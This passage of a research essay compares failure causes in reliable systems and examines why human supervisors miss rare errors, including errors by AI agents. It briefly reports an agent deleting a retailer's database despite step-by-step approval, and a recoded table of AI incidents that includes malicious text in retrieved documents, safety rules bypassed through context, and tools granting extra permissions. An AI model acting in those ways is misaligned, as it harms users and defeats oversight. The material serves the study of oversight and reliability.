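(The percentages add up to slightly more than 100 because of rounding.) Administration includes maintenance (25 per cent), operations (9 per cent) and configuration (8 per cent). Maintenance was therefore as large a cause as all software, but this depends on Gray's rule of attributing a failure to maintenance if it happened while somebody was servicing the system. He says the evidence was usually circumstantial.

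Hardware still broke far more often than the table suggests. Gray calculated that the sample had about 50,000 hardware faults, of which fewer than one in a thousand interrupted service. Software faults were also common. He guessed that Tandem's four million lines of code contained several thousand bugs, but when a bug made a process fail, a backup could take over and repeat the operation. He thought this usually worked because bugs that survive years of testing appear only under unusual conditions, such as a full disc or two events in an unlucky order, and those conditions have often passed by the second attempt.

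Gray also compared Tandem's systems with conventional ones. Hardware, software and operations each failed more than 500 times less often on Tandem's systems, but in about the same proportions, which fits poorly with a simple theory that causes shift as systems become more reliable. The comparison is loose because the figures for conventional systems came from other studies. The similar proportions would make sense if Tandem's design masked every kind of fault to a similar degree, and Gray says that the design tolerated some human mistakes too.

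His decision to exclude new products also affects the mix of causes. He described their recurring problems as all being in hardware or software. If the 59 failures he left out were all of that kind, including them would reduce administration's share from 42 to about 27 per cent and raise the combined share of hardware and software from 43 to about 63 per cent. The published table describes mature products fairly, but a customer with a new machine would have seen a larger share of hardware and software failures.

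### The shift to software by 1990

Five years later, *A census of Tandem system availability between 1985 and 1990* (Gray, 1990) reported a "dramatic shift". Software now accounted for 62 per cent of reported outages and operations for 15 per cent, while hardware faults and hardware maintenance were no longer major sources.

Software's share of outages could have risen from 25 to 62 per cent even if software had failed exactly as often in both years. Outages from all other causes combined would have had to fall by about 80 per cent, reducing total outages by 60 per cent. Gray did find a clear improvement in hardware and maintenance, which explains at least part of the rise in software's share.

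Most of the apparent fall in human error, from 42 per cent in 1985 to 15 per cent later, may have been in maintenance. The 1985 figure included maintenance, while the later one covers only operations. Operations and configuration together came to 17 per cent in 1985, so if the later operations category includes configuration, the operators' share hardly changed.

Operators may also have under-reported their mistakes. Gray reasonably suspected this in 1985, because an operator who crashes a system is less likely to tell the manufacturer. He estimated that customers reported 75 per cent of hardware outages but only 30 per cent of those caused by their own application software. For operations to have caused as many outages as software in 1990, customers would have had to report software outages at about four times the rate of operator errors, for example 80 per cent against 20 per cent. That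 gap is large but conceivable given his earlier estimates, so software's lead over operations is less certain than the percentages suggest.

The finding about hardware is much more robust to under-reporting. If operators caused many outages that nobody reported, hardware's true share was even smaller. Under-reporting also cannot easily explain the change over time, unless operators had become much more secretive since 1985. Gray allowed for under-reporting and still concluded that hardware and its maintenance were no longer major causes of outages.

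The older result was still being cited twelve years after Gray's later census. *ROC Part I*, a set of slides from 2002 about human operators, uses Tandem's 42 per cent as part of its evidence that human error is the largest single source of failure.

### Telephone outages and customers' lost time

All of Gray's percentages count a brief stoppage the same as a long one. Kuhn (1997) had better data on severity for the American telephone network, because from 1992 companies had to notify the Federal Communications Commission of any outage that affected more than 30,000 customers. For each outage in the two years from April 1992, he multiplied the number of customers affected by the outage's length in minutes.

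| Cause | Outages | Share of outages | Share of customer minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by company staff | 77 | 25.4% | 13.7% |
| Errors by other people, mostly cut cables | 73 | 24.1% | 14.1% |
| Hardware | 56 | 18.5% | 7.1% |
| Software | 44 | 14.5% | 2.1% |
| Acts of nature | 32 | 10.6% | 18.3% |
| Overloads | 18 | 5.9% | 44.0% |
| Vandalism | 3 | 1.0% | 0.6% |

Company staff caused the most outages, but overloads accounted for the most customer minutes of lost service, and software for very few. The figure for overloads is too high, as Kuhn acknowledges. An overloaded exchange keeps existing calls going and refuses new ones, but the companies reported every customer it served as affected. Without overloads, acts of nature become the largest cause, with a third of the customer minutes, and software rises only to about 4 per cent. *Failure Data*, a set of slides on the same records,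 also criticises the measure for giving a failure at two in the morning the same weight as one at two in the afternoon. Counting failed call attempts instead would avoid this problem.

Software's low share depends partly on how Kuhn classified the outages. He counted 31 outages caused by mismatched software versions, botched upgrades and wrong data entry as errors by company staff. Counting them as software failures instead would raise software's share from 14.5 to about 25 per cent of outages and from 2.1 to about 9 per cent of customer minutes. A mismatched version could equally be classed as an integration failure, since the program may have worked as designed and the person who installed it may have done the job correctly.

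Of the 44 outages that Kuhn attributed to software, 31 occurred while the software was in recovery mode. This gives some support to Hochstein's conjecture that reliable systems often fail through the parts meant to keep them reliable. About half of the code in a telephone switch detects or corrects errors, so we might expect half of the software failures to involve it by chance, but the proportion was 70 per cent. These outages were shorter, averaging 87 minutes against 188 for software failures in normal operation. Kuhn also credits the recovery software, along with staff who could restart or reroute a switch at any hour, with keeping the network available more than 99.999 per cent of the time.

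Software appears to have affected a much larger share of customers in 1990 and 1991, the two calendar years before Kuhn's period. GAO's *Telecommunications*, a fact sheet from the audit office of the US Congress, attributes about 20 per cent of the outages in those years (198 of 1,006) to software problems, but these outages accounted for 53 per cent of the customers affected (37.0 million of 69.3 million). Kuhn's averages imply a share of only about 13 per cent of affected customers in his period. The fact sheet used a lower reporting threshold, so the two counts are not strictly comparable.

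An outage in January 1990 may explain much of the gap. A malfunction spread between AT&T's switching centres and, according to *All Circuits are Busy Now*, for nine hours almost half of the calls placed through the company failed. Kuhn attributes the collapse to interactions between systems meant to keep consistent information about a failed switch. His records start more than two years later and contain no similar event. If most of the harm comes from a few very large failures, even two years of data from an entire country can make a cause look much safer or more dangerous than it is.

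### Internet services and the faults that nobody noticed

In *Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?*, Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson (2003) studied three large services, which they called Online, Content and ReadMostly. The study is a snapshot and cannot show a trend, but for two of the services it includes component failures that users never noticed, which most outage records omit.

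Online had 296 component failures in seven months, and 40 of them became service failures, meaning that users lost access or had much worse performance. Content had 205 component failures in three months, of which 56 became service failures. Hardware and software problems were the most common component failures, but operator error was the leading cause of service failures at both services. This was because redundancy hid most of the hardware and software faults but far fewer of the operators' errors.

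The researchers explain this by noting that operators tend to change files that control all or much of a service. If one of a hundred identical servers breaks, the other 99 can do its work, but no server can take over if an operator gives all hundred the wrong settings. At all three services, more than half of the operator errors that led to service failures were configuration errors. Most arose during ordinary maintenance, such as installing new software, and a minority during attempts to fix another problem.

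At ReadMostly, by contrast, networking problems caused 76 per cent of the 21 service failures. The researchers attribute this to simpler and better tested software, fewer daily changes and more spare machines. Once the service had dealt with its other problems, its network had become the weak point, as the theory of residual causes predicts. However, the evidence here comes from comparing firms, not from tracking changes over time.

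Oppenheimer and colleagues attributed each service failure to the first component that failed, and they counted operators as components. If they had used the last event before the harm instead, they would probably have assigned many of the failures to different causes. The researchers also had to read every written account themselves, because staff often filled in the database incorrectly and the recorded cause contradicted the account. Counting recorded causes without reading the accounts can therefore give misleading results.

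Content lost its problem database during the study. A configuration fault had stopped the tape backup from running for a year and a half, but nobody treated this as urgent because a second machine held another copy. One night the disc with the main copy failed, and later that evening an operator who did not know this wiped the second machine. The researchers counted both the neglected backup and the wiping as operator errors, though "arguably understandable ones". It would be just as reasonable to call the neglected backup an organisational failure, since the firm knew of the fault but considered it unimportant.

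The researchers also judged which measures would have helped Online. Testing the running service, for instance by sending an email and checking that it arrived, would have prevented or reduced 26 of 40 service failures. More redundancy would have helped with only nine. Online already used some redundancy, so it had presumably gained the easier benefits. This fits the general idea that adding more of the same remedy helps less and less, but the researchers made these judgements knowing how each failure had happened.

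### From machines to people to organisations in aviation

The claim that causes shift from machines to people and then to organisations usually comes from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization's *Safety Management Manual* divides the history of aviation safety into a technical era until the late 1960s, a human factors era from the early 1970s to the mid-1990s, and an organisational era after that. These eras describe what safety specialists worked on rather than how often each cause led to accidents, so organisational causes could have been common long before specialists began to study them.

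The first step, from machines to people, is plausible. Jet engines were more reliable than the piston engines they replaced, so mechanical failures probably became rarer per flight. Crew errors would then have caused a larger share of accidents even if crews were no worse. But investigators were also learning more about crews. Cockpit voice recorders came into general use in the 1960s, and an investigator who can hear the pilots discuss a wrong altitude is more likely to record an error than one who has only wreckage to examine.

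Researchers can check whether causes really changed by applying the same categories to old and new reports, then dividing by the number of flights. *Pilot Error in Air Carrier Mishaps* (Baker, Qiang and colleagues, 2008) did this for American airline mishaps between 1983 and 2002. The overall mishap rate stayed fairly stable while the proportion involving pilot error fell substantially. Mishaps with pilot error therefore became rarer per flight, and other mishaps became more common, including some that happened while the aircraft was parked or leaving the gate. This is a real change in causes, and it goes against the popular belief that human error comes to dominate as technology improves. The study is not much use for identifying organisational causes, because its categories concerned what the pilots did.

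The evidence for the second step, from people to organisations, is much weaker. In 1989, an Air Ontario jet crashed at Dryden in Canada after its crew took off with snow and ice on the wings. An investigator could have stopped at the captain's decision to take off, but the public inquiry under Judge Virgil Moshansky also examined the airline's management and the government's supervision of it, and found serious failings in both. The same crash could have happened under an older airline and regulator, and a similar inquiry into a crash of the 1950s might well have found similar failings. To show that organisational causes have increased, someone would have to reinvestigate the older accidents just as broadly, and much of the necessary evidence no longer exists.

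Aviation offers reasonable evidence that the mix of causes has changed, but the familiar three-stage history mostly reflects changes in what investigators looked for.

### Errors in the specification

Some failures begin before anyone builds the system. The UK Health and Safety Executive's *Out of Control* classified a small collection of industrial incidents involving control systems by the stage at which the main cause arose. Inadequate specification was the largest group, ahead of design, installation and operation. Changes made after the system entered service were also an important group.

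Specification errors might survive when others do not because testers usually check whether a system meets its specification. If the specification requires a valve to open at the wrong pressure, a program that opens it at that pressure passes every test. Better testing therefore removes programming errors but leaves specification errors, such as the one that destroyed the Mars Polar Lander. But the Executive's collection was small and was not a random sample, and an analyst can often say afterwards that the specification should have covered whatever went wrong. The collection also does not track incidents over time, so it does not show that the share of specification errors grew.

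Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems*, avoids part of this problem by comparing different errors within the same projects. She studied errors that engineers found while testing the software of two NASA spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. The errors that could have endangered the spacecraft had different origins from the rest. They arose most often because the written requirements differed from what the spacecraft needed, or because programmers misunderstood how their software would interact with other parts of the system.

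Testing caught these errors, so they are not residual incidents and do not show which errors remained at launch. Still, they suggest that a team could remove most of its bugs while making less progress against the dangerous ones. Many of the errors Lutz studied arose between the software and the rest of the spacecraft. The corresponding failures in an AI system would be integration failures.

### What carries over to AI

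The most useful lesson for AI probably comes from Online and Content: the most common faults can differ from the most common causes of incidents, because barriers hide some faults better than others. This is another reason for AI developers to log the actions that a barrier blocks, just as these two services logged component failures.

Tandem's barriers relied on modules that could detect their own faults and stop. Engineers can define a wrong value for a memory chip and check for it, but nobody has a complete specification for a trained model, and its wrong answers may have the same form as right ones. Repeating the task is also less effective if the model misunderstands the request in the same way each time. A backup model may therefore not hide errors as well as a backup disc did.

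AI models also differ in how often they are replaced. Gray found that new and changing systems failed more often, and he could exclude new products and still keep most of his data. AI developers may replace a model within months, before anyone has enough experience to call it mature, so the early failures that Gray could set aside may always be part of the data on AI. Keeping an old model is not clearly safer. A Tandem study found that a high percentage of outages came from known bugs that had a fix the customer had not installed. Most customers chose to wait for the next major release and relied on duplicate hardware to protect them until then. Users of AI systems often have no equivalent protection.

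The older records contain almost nothing about deliberate attacks. Vandalism caused three of the 303 telephone outages. Oppenheimer and colleagues excluded break-ins and other security incidents because the three services recorded them inconsistently. These records therefore cannot show how attacks would change the mix of causes for an AI agent that reads emails and web pages from strangers.

AI agents also do work that operators used to do, including making configuration changes, where redundancy did little to hide errors. Gray's main recommendation in 1985 was to reduce administrators' mistakes by building systems that configured themselves. *Critical Infrastructures You Can Trust* describes how an operator who installed a corrupted address database in July 1997 cut off access to about a million websites, but it warns that automating the operator's job is not necessarily a solution. Hochstein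 points out that agents can do complex work and still behave in ways that no person would have expected. Procedures designed around the typical mistakes of human administrators may therefore miss the mistakes agents make.

If a firm gives an AI agent the same control over a whole service that its operators had, the agent's mistakes will be as hard to mask as theirs were. The firm may then record fewer operator errors and more model failures, even if the same wrong settings bring down the service as often as before.

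## Experiments on people who supervise systems that seldom fail

Firms that give operators' work to an AI agent often keep a person to check it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Pan and colleagues studied 86 deployed systems and found that 74 per cent relied mainly on human evaluation. As models improve, the people checking them will see fewer errors, and if they miss a larger share of those errors as a result, the firm will lose part of the improvement.

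### Why monitoring is a hard job

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process can increase problems with its human operators. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can. This leaves operators mainly to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and those who do little else become worse at both.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator adjusts a process smoothly, while an unpractised one makes it swing around the target and then cannot tell whether the readings reflect a fault or their own clumsy corrections. Operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes arrived up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for its condition, but nobody has that time in an emergency. Bainbridge also worried that the first people to monitor automated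 plants relied on skills from manual operation that their successors would not have.

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge cited research from 1950 suggesting that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

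Bainbridge's most serious objection is that firms install a computer because it decides faster or better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check its decisions. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable. Reviewers of AI-written code are in a similar position, since anyone who could verify each line as fast as the agent wrote it would have little need for the agent. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training. She relied mainly on examples from process plants and cockpits, so she could predict that supervision would weaken but not by how much.

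### Constant and changing reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well people monitor an automated system. Forty people used a flight simulator in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions, and the researchers recorded whether they noticed the malfunctions it missed. The routine's detection rate either stayed constant, at a low or a high level, or switched between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had a constant detection rate were substantially worse at noticing missed malfunctions than people whose routine varied.

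The researchers called this complacency. But they compared constant with changing reliability, so the result does not show that a more reliable routine makes supervisors less alert. A model with constant but mediocre reliability might also make them complacent.

When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. Each session lasted only 30 minutes, so this result is consistent with Bainbridge's half-hour limit. It suggests that people neglected the monitoring because they had other work to do, as do most people who supervise AI agents.

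### When errors are rare

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) varied how often targets appeared in pictures somewhat like those on an airport baggage scanner. People missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. Wolfe and colleagues proposed that each time people correctly report no target, they search the next picture for a little less time, until they stop too early to find a target that is there.

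Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that people often saw the target just after pressing the wrong key. They asked 20 young adults to look for tools among toys, clothes and other objects in 1,400 pictures, and let half reverse their previous answer. Among those who could not, misses rose from 10 per cent when half of the pictures contained a tool to 31 per cent when 2 per cent did. Among those who could, misses rose from 4 to 10 per cent, which was not a statistically significant increase. An undo key would be a simple remedy, but in later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage it did not eliminate the rise in misses.

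Hurried key presses are also unlikely to explain misses by experts who spend a minute on each image. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening over nine months. Even with these cases, only about 1 per cent of the images showed cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30 per cent of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the images showed cancer, and missed 12 per cent of the cancers.

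Differences between the clinic and the laboratory other than rarity may also have affected the results. A standard statistical model of such decisions predicts that false alarms would have fallen from 27 per cent in the laboratory to about 10 per cent in the clinic if the radiologists had only become more reluctant to report a suspicious image. They fell to 20 per cent, so something else may have made the images harder to read in the clinic. However, the clinic's figure comes from only 50 readings.

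Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before reporting one. This criterion shifted towards "absent" by about 1.8 standard deviations, but rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity, or how well people could tell a target from everything else. The shift was larger when people learned after every picture whether they had been right. Most people who approve an AI system's work get no such immediate feedback, so these experiments may exaggerate the effect for them. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, possibly because journals favoured striking results. At least one medical experiment, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, found no rise in misses for rarer targets even among novices, possibly because its task was easy.

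Few of these experiments tested rates below 1 per cent, where good AI systems might operate. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed data from millions of searches in a game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. The rare items were mixed with more common ones, so the task is more like watching for an unusual type of AI error than supervising a model that hardly ever errs.

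### What a weaker check costs

Suppose a model makes one error in 100 tasks and its supervisor misses 10 per cent of the errors, so that one task in 1,000 goes wrong. A model 100 times more reliable makes one error in 10,000 tasks. If the supervisor now misses half of the errors, one task in 20,000 goes wrong, which makes the whole system only 20 times more reliable.

| Model errs | Supervisor misses | Tasks that go wrong | Outputs read per error caught |
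|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 111 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 11,111 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 1 in 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 73% | about 1 in 13,700 | about 37,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 1 in 10,000 | none caught |

Players missed 73 per cent of the rarest items. In general, if the model's errors fall by a factor of k and the supervisor's miss rate rises from b₁ to b₂, incidents fall by a factor of k × b₁/b₂. A supervisor who used to miss 10 per cent of errors can undo at most a tenfold improvement, because the miss rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. If the model improves by more than that, the system is safer even if the supervisor stops looking. Smaller improvements can make the system less safe. If the model's errors fall by half and the miss rate rises from 10 to 30 per cent, incidents increase by half.

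Cancers were about 50 times rarer in the clinic's mammograms than in the laboratory's, and radiologists missed 2.5 times as large a share of them. They still missed fewer cancers per 1,000 images in the clinic (three, compared with 60 in the laboratory), because the higher miss rate offset only a small part of the effect of cancers being rarer.

The last column of the table may matter more to a firm than the miss rate. With the first model, a supervisor catches one error in every 111 outputs, and with the second, perhaps one in every 20,000. Unless the errors are very costly, managers could reasonably decide that their staff's time is better spent on other work.

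Even fully alert supervisors may miss a larger share if the remaining errors are subtler.

### Programmers and doctors using current AI

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six small programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it visibly failed the automatic checks. In the other two, it passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement or mishandled an unusual case. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. The researchers had results for 71 of these silent defects, and participants failed to fix 43 of them. In 34 of those 43 cases, participants rated their confidence in the solution four or five out of five.

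The agent was wrong in two thirds of the tasks, so rarity cannot explain these misses. The defects were hard to see, and people spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed one, against 10.8 minutes where they found it. The miss rate was already 61 per cent, so it could not even double with a better agent. The human check on subtle defects may therefore be weak at any error rate, with less room to get worse as the agent improves.

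The seven advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the silent defects and the six beginners fixed 17 per cent, but people who often used AI agents did no better than people who seldom did. Alertness seemed to fade quickly after a visible failure. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came straight after one, but only one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the difference could easily shrink in a larger experiment. Overall, participants fixed about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure (39 per cent) as after one (40 per cent).

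Doctors sometimes accept wrong advice more readily when it looks well supported. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8 per cent of questions correctly on their own and 82.6 per cent with a language model. When the model was wrong, they resisted its answer 92 per cent of the time if it had no supporting citation, but only 35 per cent if it had a citation that they thought supported it. Citations also increased how often they adopted correct advice, from 34 to 77 per cent. Physicians who already liked an answer may have judged its sources more generously, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference.

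Explanations of an AI's recommendations may not protect people from its errors either. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study in which Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased AI recommendations about invented patients. The clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not eliminate the harm.

A trial with a model that was rarely wrong had a more encouraging result. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists saw an incorrect prediction in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3 per cent). In 12 of these 120 (10 per cent), the pathologist adopted the model's error and became less accurate. However, the pathologists knew they were in a trial, and the count excludes cases they would have got wrong anyway.

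*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that, on 122 difficult questions, AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right. Where the AI was wrong, its help did not make people less accurate on average, but it brought no reliable gain either, since the 5.3-point change was not statistically significant.

None of these experiments showed people the same AI errors at different rates, as Evans and colleagues did with cancers. Researchers could put the same 50 defects into two streams of code changes, one with half of the changes faulty and the other with one in 1,000 faulty. But the second stream would require 50,000 reviews, which is probably why researchers have preferred smaller experiments.

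### Users who approve actions in advance

Many users of coding agents have stopped reviewing each action. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it act without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users do so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupt it more, in around 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with about ten sessions, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints Anthropic's analysis.

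Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to watching and intervening when necessary. That could be an improvement, since the retailer's engineer approved each action separately and still let the agent delete the database.

Still, a count of interruptions does not measure how many errors users caught. Users may interrupt an agent because they have changed their mind, and experienced users may interrupt more often because they attempt harder tasks. People who continue for hundreds of sessions may also differ from those who give up early. Dissanayake and colleagues found that frequent users of agents were no better at fixing silent defects, which is a reason to doubt that experienced users catch more errors, although the participants worked on short tasks in a laboratory.

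### Planted errors and selective escalation

If rarity makes people reluctant to report errors, a firm could plant some. To raise the error rate from one in 10,000 outputs to one in 100, it would have to plant about 100 errors for every real one. If this brought the supervisor's miss rate back down from 50 to 10 per cent, missed real errors would fall from one in 20,000 outputs to one in 100,000. But the supervisor would spend most of their effort on planted errors, and somebody would have to make sure that none of these reached a customer.

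There is little evidence that interventions help people detect rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and other researchers tried seven, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and they also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when rewards were distributed unequally than when they were distributed equally, though rarity still had a stronger influence than reward.

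Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. She cited an experiment in which people performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

Planted errors are more clearly useful for measurement, and Evans and colleagues suggest inserting known cases as an audit. If a supervisor misses 30 of 100 planted errors, the firm can estimate that the true miss rate for errors of that kind is between about 21 and 40 per cent. Without such a test, the firm knows only about errors that someone eventually discovers.

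Selective escalation sends people only the outputs that seem doubtful. Suppose a million tasks contain 100 errors, and a supervisor who reads every output misses 50 of them. An automatic detector flags 80 of the errors and 20 correct outputs. The supervisor now reads only 100 outputs, most of them wrong, and might miss just eight of the errors. The detector missed another 20, so 28 errors would get through instead of 50. But a detector this precise is hard to build. If it also flagged 1 per cent of the correct outputs, the supervisor would have about 10,000 to read, and fewer than one in 100 would contain an error. If the supervisor missed 30 per cent of the flagged errors, 44 errors would get through in total.

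How much of a system's work people have to review depends on more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same target of 76 per cent reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of the first system's work and 29.6 per cent of the second's, presumably because the second was better at indicating which results were doubtful.

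Errors that the AI does not flag go unreviewed unless people also check some unflagged work. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated both approaches for the American food assistance programme. When the AI flagged 60 per cent of detectable errors instead of all of them, the number of jurisdictions that met the target for payment errors fell from 21 to 17 if staff reviewed only flagged cases, and from 27 to 25 if they also carried out ordinary reviews. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, including that people correct most of the errors the AI flags.

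### When to call it an operator failure

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest operator, even if the operator had little control and the design had made the failure likely. She calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

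The experiments support part of her argument. Fleck and Mitroff told participants that targets would be rare and urged them not to answer "absent" automatically, yet those who could not correct their answers still missed 31 per cent of the rarest targets. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* similarly says that people have little voluntary control over this effect. Telling reviewers to concentrate after they miss an error is therefore unlikely to help much.

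Some missed errors are still the operator's fault, and comparison with competent colleagues again helps to identify them. Across the tasks in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the share of silent defects that participants fixed ranged from 8 to 75 per cent. Because nearly everyone missed the hardest defect, the cause of those misses lies mainly in relying on that kind of review. "Operator failure" is a fair description when someone missed the easiest defect, which most participants fixed, provided that they had similar skills and as much time as the others.

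The colleagues must also have worked under the same conditions. In the laboratory, all six radiologists found seven of the cancers that their practice had missed in the clinic. But they knew they were in a study, and half of their cases contained cancer, so their readings alone do not show that whoever missed those seven in the clinic was careless. Likewise, investigators should compare the reactions of a safety driver in an automated car with those of other drivers who have also gone hours without an incident.

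Some people, however, knowingly skip checks. In interviews Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one user said of accepting AI output unread, "It is more of a discipline problem." It is an operator failure when a reviewer who has enough time and knows that the output matters approves it unread, even if many colleagues do the same. If they all do it because the firm expects 20 approvals an hour, there is an organisational failure as well.

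## What collections of AI incidents show about causes

Experiments can measure how often reviewers miss an error, but not how many real incidents involve a missed error rather than a faulty tool or a manager's decision. To find out, researchers gather incident reports and sort them into categories. Several such collections now exist for AI, and the kinds of failure they record differ greatly, largely because their reports come from different sources.

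### 150 incidents in systems with several AI components

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, studied 150 incidents in systems where several AI components work together. A typical system has a retriever that finds documents, a language model that writes an answer from them, tools that the model can call, and an orchestrator that controls what runs next. Of the incidents, 97 came from the public post-mortems and issue trackers of 12 open-source projects, and 53 came from companies' anonymised reports, collected between January 2024 and December 2025. Each incident had to involve at least two interacting AI components, have a documented root cause, and either affect users or trigger an alert to an on-call engineer. Paul and Nandy excluded external problems, such as cloud outages, unless the system's design had made them worse.

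Two researchers independently classified each incident by the boundary between components where the failure began. They placed 38 incidents under retrieval, 31 under generation (the language model's output), 29 under tools, 28 under orchestration and 24 under integration. Their integration category covers only problems such as mismatched data formats and exhausted rate limits, a small part of integration failure in the broader sense.

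After two rounds of reconciling their differences, the coders reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.84. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for chance alone to 1 for perfect agreement. If the figure refers to the five categories, the coders agreed on about 87 per cent of incidents. This shows that they applied the scheme in much the same way, but not that the incident reports were accurate.

At least one incident report probably gives the wrong cause or leaves out a step. A confidence threshold of 0.85 supposedly became 0.85000000000000001 when it passed between two programming languages, then failed a test for exact equality. But those two values are identical in the number format that both languages normally use, so the test would have succeeded.

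Generation accounts for only about a fifth of the incidents, but the entry rules favour other causes. A fluent wrong answer usually alerts nobody. In this collection, silent failures took 4.2 days on average to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes, and users presumably never noticed some silent failures. The requirement for a documented root cause has a similar effect. An engineer can trace a stale search index to the job that built it, but when a model answers a well-prepared question wrongly, there is often little to document beyond the wrong answer.

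The choice of sources also affects which causes appear. Users have little reason to report a language model's mistakes to the maintainers of an open-source framework, who can fix the framework but not the model connected to it. Paul and Nandy also required two AI components, which excluded simple chatbots, where the model is a larger part of what can fail.

### Recoding the 150 incidents

Paul and Nandy list the three most common failure modes in each category with their percentages, which is enough to sort most of the incidents into model, integration, operator and organisational failures.

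| Class | Failure modes (number of incidents) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Integration | Stale search index (16), tool timeouts (10), endless retries (9), changed tool formats (8), agents starved of resources (8), data type errors (8), text encoding mismatches (7), abandoned tasks (6), exhausted rate limits (5) | 77 |
| Integration, model or both | Answers invented from poor documents (12), questions that no longer resemble the documents (11), changed output format (8), malicious text in retrieved documents (6), safety rules bypassed through the context (6), extra permissions gained through tools (6) | 49 |
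| Cannot be placed | Less common modes without a description | 24 |
| Operator | None named | 0 |
| Organisational | Outside the study's scope | 0 |

None of the named modes is clearly a model failure. In the 12 incidents involving invented answers, for example, a language model received irrelevant documents and wrote a confident answer from them. It might have answered correctly from the right documents, which would make this an integration failure, but a better model might have noticed that the documents did not answer the question. Investigators could settle some of these cases by rerunning the task with the right documents. The retriever also relies on a trained model, so its failure to match an unfamiliar question with the right document could count as a model failure too.

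The model's share could therefore be anything from zero to 49 per cent, while integration's share is at least 51 per cent. These figures are good evidence that integration failures are common in systems of this kind, but they give little reason to think that the models seldom fail. They don't cover management, because Paul and Nandy excluded organisational failures such as understaffed on-call teams.

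They also tested some barriers by introducing faults into a system with six components. Checking data types at every boundary eliminated 92 per cent of failures in their narrow integration category, while checks on output quality caught 73 per cent of silent degradation. If companies got the same results, type checks would reduce the 24 integration incidents to about two, and a later collection would contain a larger share of silently wrong answers. But they tested only one system, with faults they designed themselves, so these estimates are probably optimistic.

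### Severe incidents at Microsoft

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) draws on Microsoft's internal records of hundreds of thousands of incidents between June 2020 and February 2024. The incidents occurred in services such as Azure OpenAI, which gives customers access to large language models. To study causes, the researchers kept only valid, high-severity incidents with a detailed root cause analysis. Company policy prevented them from publishing how many there were.

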